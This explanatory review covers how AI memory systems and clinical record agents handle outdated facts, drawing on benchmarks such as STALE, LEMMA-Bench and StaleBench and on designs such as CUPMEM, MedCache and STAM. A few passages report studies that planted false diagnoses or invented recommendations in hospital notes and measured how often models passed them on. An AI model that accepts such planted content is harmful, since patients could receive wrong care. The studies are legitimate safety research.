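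The team turned each remark into a short conversation and placed the two conversations among 48 unrelated ones, after filtering out any that might hint at the change. The finished histories average about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a novel.

Each scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all. The researchers asked the model each question separately so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

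| Probe | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognising that this may no longer be true |
| False premise | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which new route could they try tomorrow? | Rejecting the premise or bringing up the injury |
| Practical request | I have a meeting at the office tomorrow. How should I get there? | A plan that suits someone with a broken leg |

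Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. Its task was easier than that of the models under test, because its instructions included both remarks and an explanation of how one undid the other. When people marked 240 of the same answers, their marks matched the model's 95.8% of the time.

Most of the ten disagreements were about practical requests. People accepted 42 of the 80 answers to such requests and the judge accepted 35, so the published scores for practical requests are probably a little low.

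### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| Conflict and probe | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: outright | 92.0 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Direct: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
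| Direct: practical | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Propagated: outright | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Propagated: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Propagated: practical | 55.0 | 23.0 | 36.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised a direct conflict 92% of the time when asked about it, but when a question took the old fact for granted, it rejected the assumption only 30% of the time. A model's ability to say that a fact has lapsed is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act on that fact. This matters because people often build assumptions into requests. "Renew Mrs Hale's digoxin at 250 micrograms", for example, is a false-premise query if her dose has since changed.

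Several of these models' developers have since released newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5, so the scores may not reflect what current models can do. Xiong and colleagues later tested other models on STALE's 200 propagated conflicts, using a different set-up. One agent read the early conversations and left, four others read the rest, and the first then returned to answer the questions. With ordinary retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on the same conflicts in the original test.

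Flash is a smaller, earlier model than 3.1 Pro, so a better model can't explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues gave Flash a limited number of retrieved items instead of the whole history, and they used a different judge. Either change could have raised the score, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. Qwen3.5-122B scored only 28.3% in Xiong and colleagues' set-up.

Their system, TRACE, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 88.8% and the Qwen model's to 52.3%. A model first scans later remarks for anything that might undermine an earlier one. A second check examines each flagged pair, and if it confirms the conflict, the software withholds the old remark from the agent. In the Qwen runs, the scan flagged 5,610 pairs and the check confirmed 385 of them.

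One of those cases shows why practical requests need a separate probe. A user who was always asleep by 10:30 p.m. later mentioned a new evening job in a bookshop and a bus that got them home after midnight. The user then asked whether to accept $100 off the rent for locking the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. With ordinary retrieval, the Qwen model identified that the bedtime had changed and refused to promise a 10:30 bedtime, but its advice about the gate covered only the courtyard's safety. With TRACE, its advice included the fact that the user would probably be at work then.

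*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on real chat logs in which a user's own requirements conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 found 43% of the implicit conflicts and GPT-5.5 found 11%. The task differs from STALE's, but the low scores suggest that models have difficulty in real conversations too, not just invented ones.

### When the new fact is found but not used

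Chao and colleagues tested five memory systems, which can pick out the relevant remarks from a long history. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem scored higher (17.8%) than the same model without a memory system (8.7%).

They then traced what LightMem had stored and retrieved. For the outright and false-premise questions, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved entries in 77.5% of cases. When it was there, the system still failed 56.1% of the outright questions and 99.0% of the false-premise ones.

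The trouble started earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark. When it stores a remark, the software looks up the three most closely related old entries and checks whether they need updating. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Together, these rates mean that the old entry stayed in the store in about 98% of conflicts.

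For example, one user had lived in Seattle for years and later described settling into a new home in Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user had moved. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. It had retrieved the old entry first and the best Austin entry tenth.

The wording of false-premise questions, which repeat the old fact, must cause much of the drop in scores by itself, apart from any effect on the search. The system did far better on outright questions, even though its search ranked the old entry first about as often for those (88.2%) as for false-premise questions (84.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had no search step, and its score still fell from 92% to 30%.

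In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing a model an outdated fact alongside the current one. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

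The up-to-date facts in that test were often absurd, such as Thomas Kyd having written *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated answer was often the one the models would have learned in training, so the test probably exaggerates how strongly models favor an outdated memory. A patient's dose is not in the training data, so the old dose would have no such advantage.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models, which is how strongly a model draws on one stretch of text while processing another. The models drew very little on the old conversation while reading the new one, but drew on both when they reached the question. When they answered practical requests correctly, they tended to give relatively more attention to the new conversation. The samples were small and attention doesn't prove cause, but the pattern fits a model that doesn't reconcile the two remarks until someone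 asks a question.

### Deciding when the news arrives

In response, Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM. When it stores a new remark, it decides whether older facts still hold. In the cyclist's case, it would do this when storing the remark about the broken leg.

1. A model picks out what the new conversation reveals about the user and files it in one of 33 slots, such as "functional limitation" or "current commute mode". Some slots hold one current value and others hold several.
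2. The software compares the new entry with older ones in the same slot, then adds it, refines an old entry or replaces one.
3. A model predicts which other slots the change might affect. An injury could affect transport, so the software brings up the cycling entry although it shares no words with "broken leg".
4. A model then rules on each older entry: keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
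5. When a question arrives, the software checks what it takes for granted against these rulings, and blocks any premise that depends on a stale entry.

By marking a value as unknown, the software can invalidate an old entry before it has a new one. The third step relies on a model's general knowledge. *PACMI* instead passes a change along recorded links between memories, but ordinary conversation doesn't supply those links.

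With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The averages for each probe across both kinds of conflict are less favorable.

| System | Asking outright | False premise | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 81% | 22% | 63% |

CUPMEM's gain is very large on false premises, the fault it most directly targets, but it remains well behind Gemini on practical requests. One likely reason is that a practical request, such as "How should I get to the office?", mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, so the software has no false premise to block and must work out which entries matter.

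The small model is probably another reason. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a newer Qwen model on 60 propagated conflicts, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on practical requests, compared with 43% for propagated conflicts in the original paper. Because CUPMEM rechecks old entries after every conversation, it also used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE, which scored 58.9% on the same cases.

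CUPMEM's fixed slots are another weakness. They suit an assistant that helps with commuting and housing, but none is meant for a drug or its dose. This may partly explain why CUPMEM came last of eight systems when Haghifam and colleagues tested it on clinical records.

### Conflicts on which people might disagree

Models invented the conversations in STALE, so the people in them reveal changes in their lives rather neatly. The filler conversations come from an existing collection and don't describe the same person. Each history also contains one planned change, whereas real circumstances change repeatedly and sometimes change back.

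For instance, once a leg heals, the cycling memory may become true again. Chao and colleagues avoided this problem by dating each question to a time when the new state should still apply. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven memory systems on a set of changing facts. All seven did worse on this set than on an older memory test, by 7.3 points on average. The hardest group, with 47.3% accuracy, was labelled "rollback", presumably meaning changes that someone later reversed.

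Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday, and a careful assistant might reasonably ask before changing the user's address.

Changes of taste are harder still. Xiong and colleagues describe a user who liked familiar places and predictable outings, but later talked about exploring new neighbourhoods without a plan. The user asked whether to buy tickets for a rigidly scheduled six-hour tour. The judge failed the agent for relying on the old preference, but plenty of people enjoy both kinds of day out. Chao and colleagues' reviewers rejected scenarios that rested on loose associations, but the 95.8% agreement is on the marking of answers and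 doesn't measure how often two people would agree that the old fact had lapsed.

The false-premise questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as a colleague might. A colleague who writes that the user cycles every day may know that the user's broken leg has healed. Accepting the premise is therefore a less obvious mistake than the scores suggest, though an assistant that has the broken leg on record should at least mention it.

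A larger gap in the test is that the old fact has lapsed in all 400 scenarios. To pass the outright question, a model only has to recognise that the old belief may no longer hold, so a model that doubted every memory would do very well on it. STALE therefore can't show how often CUPMEM would wrongly retire a fact that was still true. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, also tests whether a system recognises that an old answer has become uncertain, but doubt is only useful if the system keeps what remains valid.

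Xiong and colleagues measured both errors in a separate test, where half the score came from cases in which the agent's earlier answer was still right. Wiping the agent's memory removed every invalid answer along with every valid one. An agent whose memory had been wiped would never renew Mrs Hale's old dose from memory, but it would also have forgotten any drug allergy she had told it about.

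## AI agents reading years of hospital records

The people in STALE are fictional, and each has one planned change in their life. A real patient's record can contain thousands of entries, many of them new values for the same measurement. Most of those values were correct when staff recorded them, so an agent that picks the wrong one gives an answer that looks reasonable.

In *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called LEMMA-Bench from years of hospital records. Outdated evidence was the most common cause of error in seven of the eight systems they tested. In response, they designed a memory system, also called MedCache.

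### What LEMMA-Bench asks

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised data from a Boston hospital. Chan and colleagues chose 91 patients with at least eight admissions each, for a total of 1,152 admissions. The average record covers 5.8 years and includes 2,125 laboratory results.

Experts drafted 474 multiple-choice questions. The team dropped any that a model could guess without the record, then had people check the answers twice, which left 188 questions. For each question, the agent may use only what was available by a set cut-off date. The examples below are invented.

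| Type of question | Number | What the agent must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieval | 82 | Find one fact in a long history | What is Mrs Hale's latest potassium result? |
| Cross-time | 46 | Combine entries from several dates | Has her kidney function fallen since January? |
| Cross-specialty | 60 | Combine evidence and guidelines from different specialties | Which digoxin dose suits both her heart and her kidneys? |

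### Old values as the commonest error

Chan and colleagues sorted the errors into three classes. In an outdated error, the system relied on a fact that a later one had replaced. In a missed error, it failed to find the evidence it needed, and in a fabricated error, it made something up.

The last column below is an estimate of how often each system gave an outdated answer, calculated by multiplying its error rate by the share of its errors that were outdated answers.

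| System | How it reads the record | Correct | Outdated share of errors | Outdated share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Context | Whole record at once | 70.5% | 54.9% | 16% |
| Plain retrieval | Passages similar to the question | 48.9% | 53.6% | 27% |
| Mem0 | Relevant and recent facts | 38.1% | 59.9% | 37% |
| MemGPT | Latest facts plus a summary of the rest | 61.1% | 40.7% | 16% |
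| Zep | 20 facts that best match the question's words | 73.1% | 72.1% | 19% |
| MDAgents | Whole record, one or more agents | 86.2% | 79.7% | 11% |
| Med-SRAF | Separate memories for each specialty | 78.7% | 63.9% | 14% |
| ClinicalAgents | Whole record, read twice | 91.5% | 57.2% | 5% |

Of the eight systems, only MemGPT missed evidence more often than it used outdated evidence. MDAgents had the highest share of errors from outdated evidence, mainly because it made few errors of other kinds. It gave outdated answers less often than six of the other seven systems.

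Long-Context received the whole record, including the current fact, and still gave an outdated answer to about one question in six. ClinicalAgents also received the whole record but had a lower error rate. It proposed an answer and then reread the record to check it, which may explain much of the difference, although it also received two similar past cases to compare.

The figures for Mem0, MemGPT and Zep come from simplified versions that Chan and colleagues programmed to imitate how each product chooses memories. Their version of Zep matches words, whereas the actual product uses a graph that tracks time, so it might have made fewer errors from outdated facts.

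In one question, the systems had to give a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds. Long-Context, Mem0 and Zep all gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same admission.

The two numbers could lead to opposite decisions. If the patient were on a heparin drip, a typical dosing chart would call for less heparin at 102.8 seconds and more at 38.6. Like Mrs Hale's old dose, the wrong answer matches a real entry in the record.

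Chan and colleagues also wrote 360 multiple-choice questions about the current laboratory values of intensive care patients, using records from a different collection. Every wrong option was another result of the same test from the same stay. MedCache answered 85.6% correctly and a system that read the whole record answered 84.2% correctly, so both chose a real result from the wrong time on about one question in seven.

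Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of how much such errors matter to patients. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, a 2026 evaluation, tested an agent on the long records of people with a blood cancer and measured this more directly. A senior haematologist judged that 33 of 469 answers (7.0%) contained clinically significant errors, but did not classify the errors by whether the evidence was out of date.

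### Giving each fact a period of validity

MedCache turns entries in the record into separate facts. For each fact, it stores the value, the source, the time of the event, the time when the information became available, and the period during which the fact counts as current. When a question arrives, the software identifies which facts are valid at that moment and passes on only the relevant ones.

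The right interval depends on the type of fact, as with Karhade's shelf lives. A drug order might stay valid from the day it starts until someone stops or replaces it, so Mrs Hale's 250-microgram order would expire when the 125-microgram one began. A potassium result might expire at the next potassium test, or after a few days if nobody repeats the test. A pneumonia diagnosis should end when she recovers, but a heart failure diagnosis may have no end date.

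MedCache also keeps earlier values of measurements that change quickly, within a limited window. An agent can't tell whether kidney function is falling if the memory holds only the latest result. Chan and colleagues don't publish the length of the window for each type of fact, so other researchers would have to choose their own.

To test the idea, the team added irrelevant facts to the records but did not change the questions or correct answers. The largest version added 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 facts from other specialties.

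| System | Original record | Heaviest version |
|---|---|---|
| MedCache | .708 | .708 |
| Plain retrieval | .542 | .208 |
| Word matching | .333 | .208 |
| Whole record | .417 | .333 |
| Most recent facts only | .417 | .375 |

Keeping only the most recent facts gave some protection from the added clutter, but it led to wrong answers to most questions even on the original record, because an old fact can still be current.

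Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 questions. If so, plain retrieval fell from 13 correct answers to 5. The test also suits MedCache, because the researchers added the kind of outdated value that its intervals are meant to remove. MedCache still got 29% of the questions wrong, even though its filter kept the correct fact every time, so removing stale facts did not prevent every error.

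MedCache scored 93.6% on the full set of 188 questions, only about four questions more than ClinicalAgents, but it used less than a third as much text. In a separate run, turning off the validity intervals cut the overall score from 92.0% to 84.0%. Most of that loss came from the cross-time questions, where correct answers fell from 43 to 33 out of 46.

Turning off the component that chooses which specialties' memories to search lowered the score more, to 76.6%. So choosing where to search contributes more to MedCache's score, even though outdated evidence was the largest class of error in the older systems.

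MedCache also lost its advantage on two existing sets of questions about clinical notes, where it scored 63.2% and 44.0%, while a model that read all of the patient's notes scored 76.0% and 82.5%. Sorting facts into intervals and specialties can discard details that a direct reading would keep.

### Moving old facts into a history store

Haghifam and colleagues' system, STAM (state-transition-aware memory), checks whether a fact is out of date when new information arrives, as CUPMEM does. It keeps two stores: ACTIVE for facts it treats as current, and HISTORY for those that have been superseded or resolved.

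Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor stops her digoxin altogether.

1. A model extracts the statement "digoxin stopped" from the new entry.
2. It links the statement to related memories, using labels such as "treatment for" and "monitoring for".
3. The software searches for memories that the news might affect. A search by similarity finds the old dose. The links can also lead it to a plan to measure the patient's heart rhythm, even if that plan never mentions digoxin.
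4. A model decides which of these memories still hold. It moves the others to HISTORY with a reason and, if there is one, a link to the newer fact.

The agent can then answer questions about her current drugs from ACTIVE alone, and use both stores to answer why she felt sick in February.

Haghifam and colleagues checked these decisions on MedMemoryBench, a set of invented patients with chronic diseases who each talk to a doctor 101 times. They measured how many of the known replacements the system recorded and how often it archived a fact that was still current. STALE doesn't test for that mistake because every old fact in it has lapsed.

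| Method | Replacements found | False archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| Similarity search and a model's judgement | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| Full STAM, with links | 53.9% | 7.6% |

The fixed rule lets a new value replace any fact except a record of a one-off event. Most of the improvement in finding replacements came from using a search and a model's judgement instead of that rule. The links added only 2.3 points, but they kept many facts from being wrongly archived. Even the full system missed nearly half of the replacements, so many outdated facts could still look current.

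Better sorting also did not always produce better answers. On MedMemoryBench, GPT-5 scored 52.9% with the memories that STAM selected and 63.2% with the raw record. The raw record was too long for 329 of the 496 questions, so the researchers removed the oldest entries until it fit. That may have helped GPT-5 by removing some stale facts, though it must have removed some useful ones too.

STAM seems to have scored lower than the raw record because it passed on too few memories. When Haghifam and colleagues gave GPT-5 everything in both stores, the score rose to 63.8%, level with the raw record. On the 50 questions about changes in a patient's state, where STAM ought to help most, STAM scored 68% and the raw record 66%, a difference of one question.

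STAM was more useful to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 37.4% with it and 30.5% with as much of the raw record as it could fit. Much of that gain may come from the shorter input. When the researchers kept the memory system but stopped it from moving anything to HISTORY, the small model's scores on four tests fell by only 0.8 to 3.2 points.

Deleting the old facts would have been a mistake. On a test built from MIMIC-IV records, GPT-5's score fell from 85.3 to 53.5 when the researchers withheld HISTORY, where the old facts were kept. Many questions about a patient concern the past, and some facts in HISTORY may have been put there in error.

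### Summaries that inherit the record's errors

An agent can also find the entry it was looking for and still be misled because the entry is wrong. In the best experiments on this problem, researchers plant false statements rather than stale ones, but a summary could pass on either in the same way.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used records of 300 hospital stays that predate AI-written notes. One model reworded a passage in a patient's notes, then wrote a second version that also mentioned a diagnosis not in the record and said doctors had not ruled it out. Another model summarised the stay from each version. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared only in the summary made from the second version.

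The main model carried over 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second.

The summaries were faithful to the notes in that they almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility, as the models' instructions required. The two models whose summaries were rated most accurate also carried over the most planted diagnoses, perhaps because they left out less of the notes.

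Summaries with and without the planted diagnosis scored similarly on general measures of quality. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a clear difference, and both differences were tiny. A hospital that monitored only average summary quality could therefore miss an error that changed a patient's care.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged that only 14 were unsupported by the record, so the main rates include some reasonable suspicions. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

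Models may also accept false claims in hospital notes too readily. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models. The researchers inserted one invented recommendation into real discharge summaries, and the models accepted it almost 47% of the time, compared with only 9% for false claims in Reddit posts. A stale dose in a discharge summary would look just as authoritative.

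#### Notes that AI drafts from speech

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, can repeat errors in what people say. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The interpreter followed a script with 20 deliberate mistakes. Of the two scribes tested, one repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12.

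In one scene, the patient said "he wheezes when he breathes" in Spanish, and the interpreter left it out. One scribe recorded the wheezing anyway, presumably because it had picked up the original Spanish, but the other recorded only a cough. An agent that has only the finished note cannot check the original speech for details the note omits.

Scribes can also create lasting errors by recording a momentary plan as a completed action. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors by three scribes already in use, describes a clinician who suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. The note recorded that the patient received the thumb splint. In another case, the note listed a heart tracing as done while the clinician was still arranging it. Doctors who later copied either line would repeat the error.

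#### What reviewers notice

Doctors who check AI summaries may not notice that a fact is outdated. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed doctors' comments on 147 summaries by an early version of GPT-4. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. None of the study's categories for comments covered errors that a summary had copied from its source.

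In one of the five, the cardiologist had called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve severe, but the summary called it moderate. According to the doctor's comment, the clinic note also discussed earlier heart scans. If one of those scans had shown moderate narrowing, the summary had reported a stale fact rather than an invented one.

AI summaries can put events in the wrong order even after doctors edit them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents made over 20% fewer edits to AI drafts than to summaries by doctors. Senior doctors found slightly more false statements in the edited AI versions, and attributed many of them to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. A summary that reverses the order in which a drug was started and stopped gives the reader outdated information about the patient's treatment.

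Duke University's health system uses an agent called Scout that links every claim to its source in the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Scout kept no memories between tasks during that time, so it could not save a patient's dose and reuse it months later.

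In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about doses could spot the mistake. Duke told Scout to reproduce medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose. That should prevent arithmetic errors, but Scout could still quote "250 micrograms" from Mrs Hale's note of 9 March, with a working link to the note.

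### When the latest entry is a copy

Choosing the latest entry would have given the right clotting time, because the laboratory recorded a new result each time it tested the patient's blood. The same rule fails for Mrs Hale's digoxin, because the latest entry is the copied note of 9 March.

MedCache and STAM could both make this mistake. MedCache extracts facts from notes as well as orders, so it might treat the line of 9 March as a new dose and mark the correct one as no longer valid. STAM considers an entry's content as well as its arrival time, but nothing in a copied line such as "takes digoxin 250 micrograms" shows that it describes January. In either system, the update would then have replaced a correct memory with a stale one.

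Software can look for copies by comparing sentences. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, found repeated sentences in 484 of 500 hospital admissions. It compares the sets of words in two sentences, A and B:

similarity = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in either)

A score of at least 0.8 counts as a repeat. Suppose a doctor changes only the dose, from 250 to 125, in "Continue digoxin 250 micrograms once daily and repeat kidney function in three months". The two versions share 12 of the 14 different words they contain between them, which gives a score of 0.86. If the software treats numbers like other words, it will label the corrected sentence a repeat of the old one, and a display that hides repeats could then hide the correction.

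Requiring an exact match would avoid that problem, but it would miss copies that an AI tool had reworded. When Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite copied notes without changing their content, the typical rewrite scored only 0.65 for word overlap with the original, where 1 means the same words. For example, an AI tool might turn "digoxin 250 micrograms once daily" into "remains on 0.25 mg of digoxin each morning", which gives the same dose but shares only the word "digoxin" with the original.

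## Whether showing dates helps a model choose the current fact

If the clinic's agent retrieves both of Mrs Hale's digoxin doses, the obvious way to help it choose is to show the date of each. In recent experiments, correct dates helped models a great deal, but when a stale fact had a newer date than the current fact, it misled some models almost every time.

### Why a search can't prefer the current version

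*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner, changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Murshed put each version of a fact into a memory store as a short sentence, then asked for the current value. Murshed used 424 of the facts to adjust the methods and the other 468 to compare them.

For example, the store might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later sentence giving his team as TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" names the rider but not the team, so both sentences match it about equally well. Any difference in their similarity scores comes from the wording of the team names, not from which team is current.

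An ordinary similarity search put a stale sentence first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Putting the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%.

This worked less well for the 45 facts with three or more versions, where only 53.3% of first results were correct. The software compared two versions, and often neither was the current one. The same problem would arise with a patient whose dose has changed several times.

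### Old versions left in the context

Sorting by date reorders the search results but doesn't remove any. An agent usually receives several results, and in this test it received five. Murshed uses the term contamination for cases where the results include both the current version and a stale one, which happened for 97.4% of the questions, with or without sorting.

Murshed gave two models the five results and asked them the question. When the sentences had no dates, sorting raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 61.1% to 67.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 55.8% to 32.9%.

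Qwen tended to repeat whichever version it read last. When it saw only the current sentence and an old one, it answered correctly 85.0% of the time if the current one came last and 31.4% if it came first. Sorting put the current sentence first, so the old ones were closer to the question. Reversing the sorted results raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%.

Murshed then compared two memory systems, one that kept every version of a fact and one that overwrote the old version when a new one arrived. Both returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so their outputs differed only in the other four results.

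| Reading model | Old versions kept | Old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, no dates | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, years shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

A developer who checked only the first search result would have rated the two systems equal, although Qwen's answers differed by 65.6 percentage points between them. Showing the year of each sentence closed the gap for Qwen and almost closed it for GLM. Without the years, the sentences contradicted each other and nothing showed which was current, so a careful human reader might have done no better.

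Other evidence is less encouraging about small models. In the test by Poikarayil and colleagues, where many of the new facts contradicted common knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B often chose the outdated statement even though the prompt explained the order of the statements. When the researchers let the search return up to 512 tokens of text instead of 64, the model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the retrieved text always included the newest statement.

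### Recognising that two statements concern one fact

Overwriting removes contamination, but the software first has to match a new sentence to a fact it already holds. This was easy in Murshed's first test because every sentence gave the person's or organisation's full name. People rarely repeat full names when they write. They might introduce the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard by his full name and then call him Ebrard. Murshed therefore repeated the test with short names in later sentences.

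The table gives the share of questions for which the first result was current.

| How the software matched sentences | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name from a list | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a set threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Judgement of a language model, GLM-4.6 | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling of a listed name | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List that also includes every short name | 97.2% | 77.6% |
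| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching failed because it treated "Ebrard" and "Marcelo Ebrard" as different names, so the software stored the two sentences as separate facts. Even perfect matching lost some accuracy, because the search still had to connect a question with the full name to a sentence with the short one. Applying the approximate spelling match to the question as well raised its score from 71.4% to 83.1%.

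The language model's low score is surprising, since a person would find these matches easy. The model received the four most similar stored sentences, which usually included the right one, but it often didn't treat the new sentence as an update. Murshed tried only one model with one prompt and didn't give it the list of names, so a better set-up might do well.

For Mrs Hale, the software would have to match Lanoxin to digoxin, the drug it is a brand of, and 0.25 mg to 250 micrograms. It could also make the opposite mistake and overwrite one of two strengths that a patient takes together. Marking the old entry as invalid instead of deleting it would make that mistake reversible. In Murshed's test, when matching was good, this was as accurate as deletion but took about twice the storage.

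### When dates or the order of arrival are wrong

Sorting uses the dates attached to statements, while simple overwriting keeps whichever statement arrives last. Murshed shuffled the dates and the arrival order in turn to see how each change affected the share of correct first results.

| Method | Both correct | Dates shuffled | Arrival order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort results by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
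| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the date is newer | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

The best method therefore depends on whether the dates or the order of arrival is more reliable. In a hospital, a doctor may finish Tuesday's note on Friday, after the patient's dose changed on Thursday. An agent that overwrote its memory with the latest arrival would replace Thursday's dose with Tuesday's. When an old version arrived late for a quarter of the facts in StaleBench, the score for simple overwriting fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. For those facts, the memory held only the old value, so a reader would see no contradiction and have no reason to suspect an error.

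All three methods would fail on the copied note of 9 March, because it is dated later than the correct order and also arrived later.

### Memory products that lose track of what is current

Murshed also ran existing memory software on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the product Zep, marks a stored fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it. It did this 157 times for 179 changes, but its default search did not use the marks and returned valid and invalid facts together. Only 34.7% of first results were current. When Murshed moved the valid facts to the top, that share rose to 83.3%, and Qwen's answers improved from 59.3% to 89.3% correct.

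An older release of Mem0, another product, compared new statements with stored ones and could replace the stored ones, but a newer release (2.0.11) only added statements by default. Neither release returned a date showing when a memory was true, so developers could not get dates from Mem0's output to show the model.

Automatically editing old memories also has risks. In a third method, called ERASE, a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new fact and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of the reading model's answers were correct. When the smaller Qwen model made them, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new fact didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts.

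Newer models also depend on what the store records. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) gave models a summary of a memory store. The summary listed topics and counted current, superseded, cancelled and expired records, but left out their contents. The models had to judge whether the store held an outdated record, such as a cancelled trip, that could make the answer to a question wrong.

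The score was the chance that a model would rate a question with such a record above a question without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.84 when the summary named only the superseded topics, and 0.91 when it also named the cancelled and expired ones. In a related test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.82 with an accurate summary, but 0.71 with the information that one memory system had recorded.

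### A stale note with a newer date

The years shown to the models in StaleBench were correct. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when the years are misleading. They used four Qwen3 models, all small by current standards, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Hu and Ramachandran wrote 150 scenarios in which a model has to choose between a current value and a stale one, including some about airport gates and home cities. In one scenario, the model has to choose a meeting room. The calendar gives Room B, but a saved note gives Room A. The calendar is right in every version of the task. The researchers measured reliance, the share of cases in which the model acted on the stale value.

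Without a saved note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain, outdated note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the other three in almost none. The researchers then made the note more convincing in three steps, for example by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. With the most convincing version, the smallest model relied on the note in 63% of cases, the next two in 72% and 93%, and the largest in 100%.

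Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note independently, which gave 16 combinations, to find out which features mattered. The effect of a feature is the average reliance in the eight combinations that include it minus the average in the eight that don't. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the label "notes" | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
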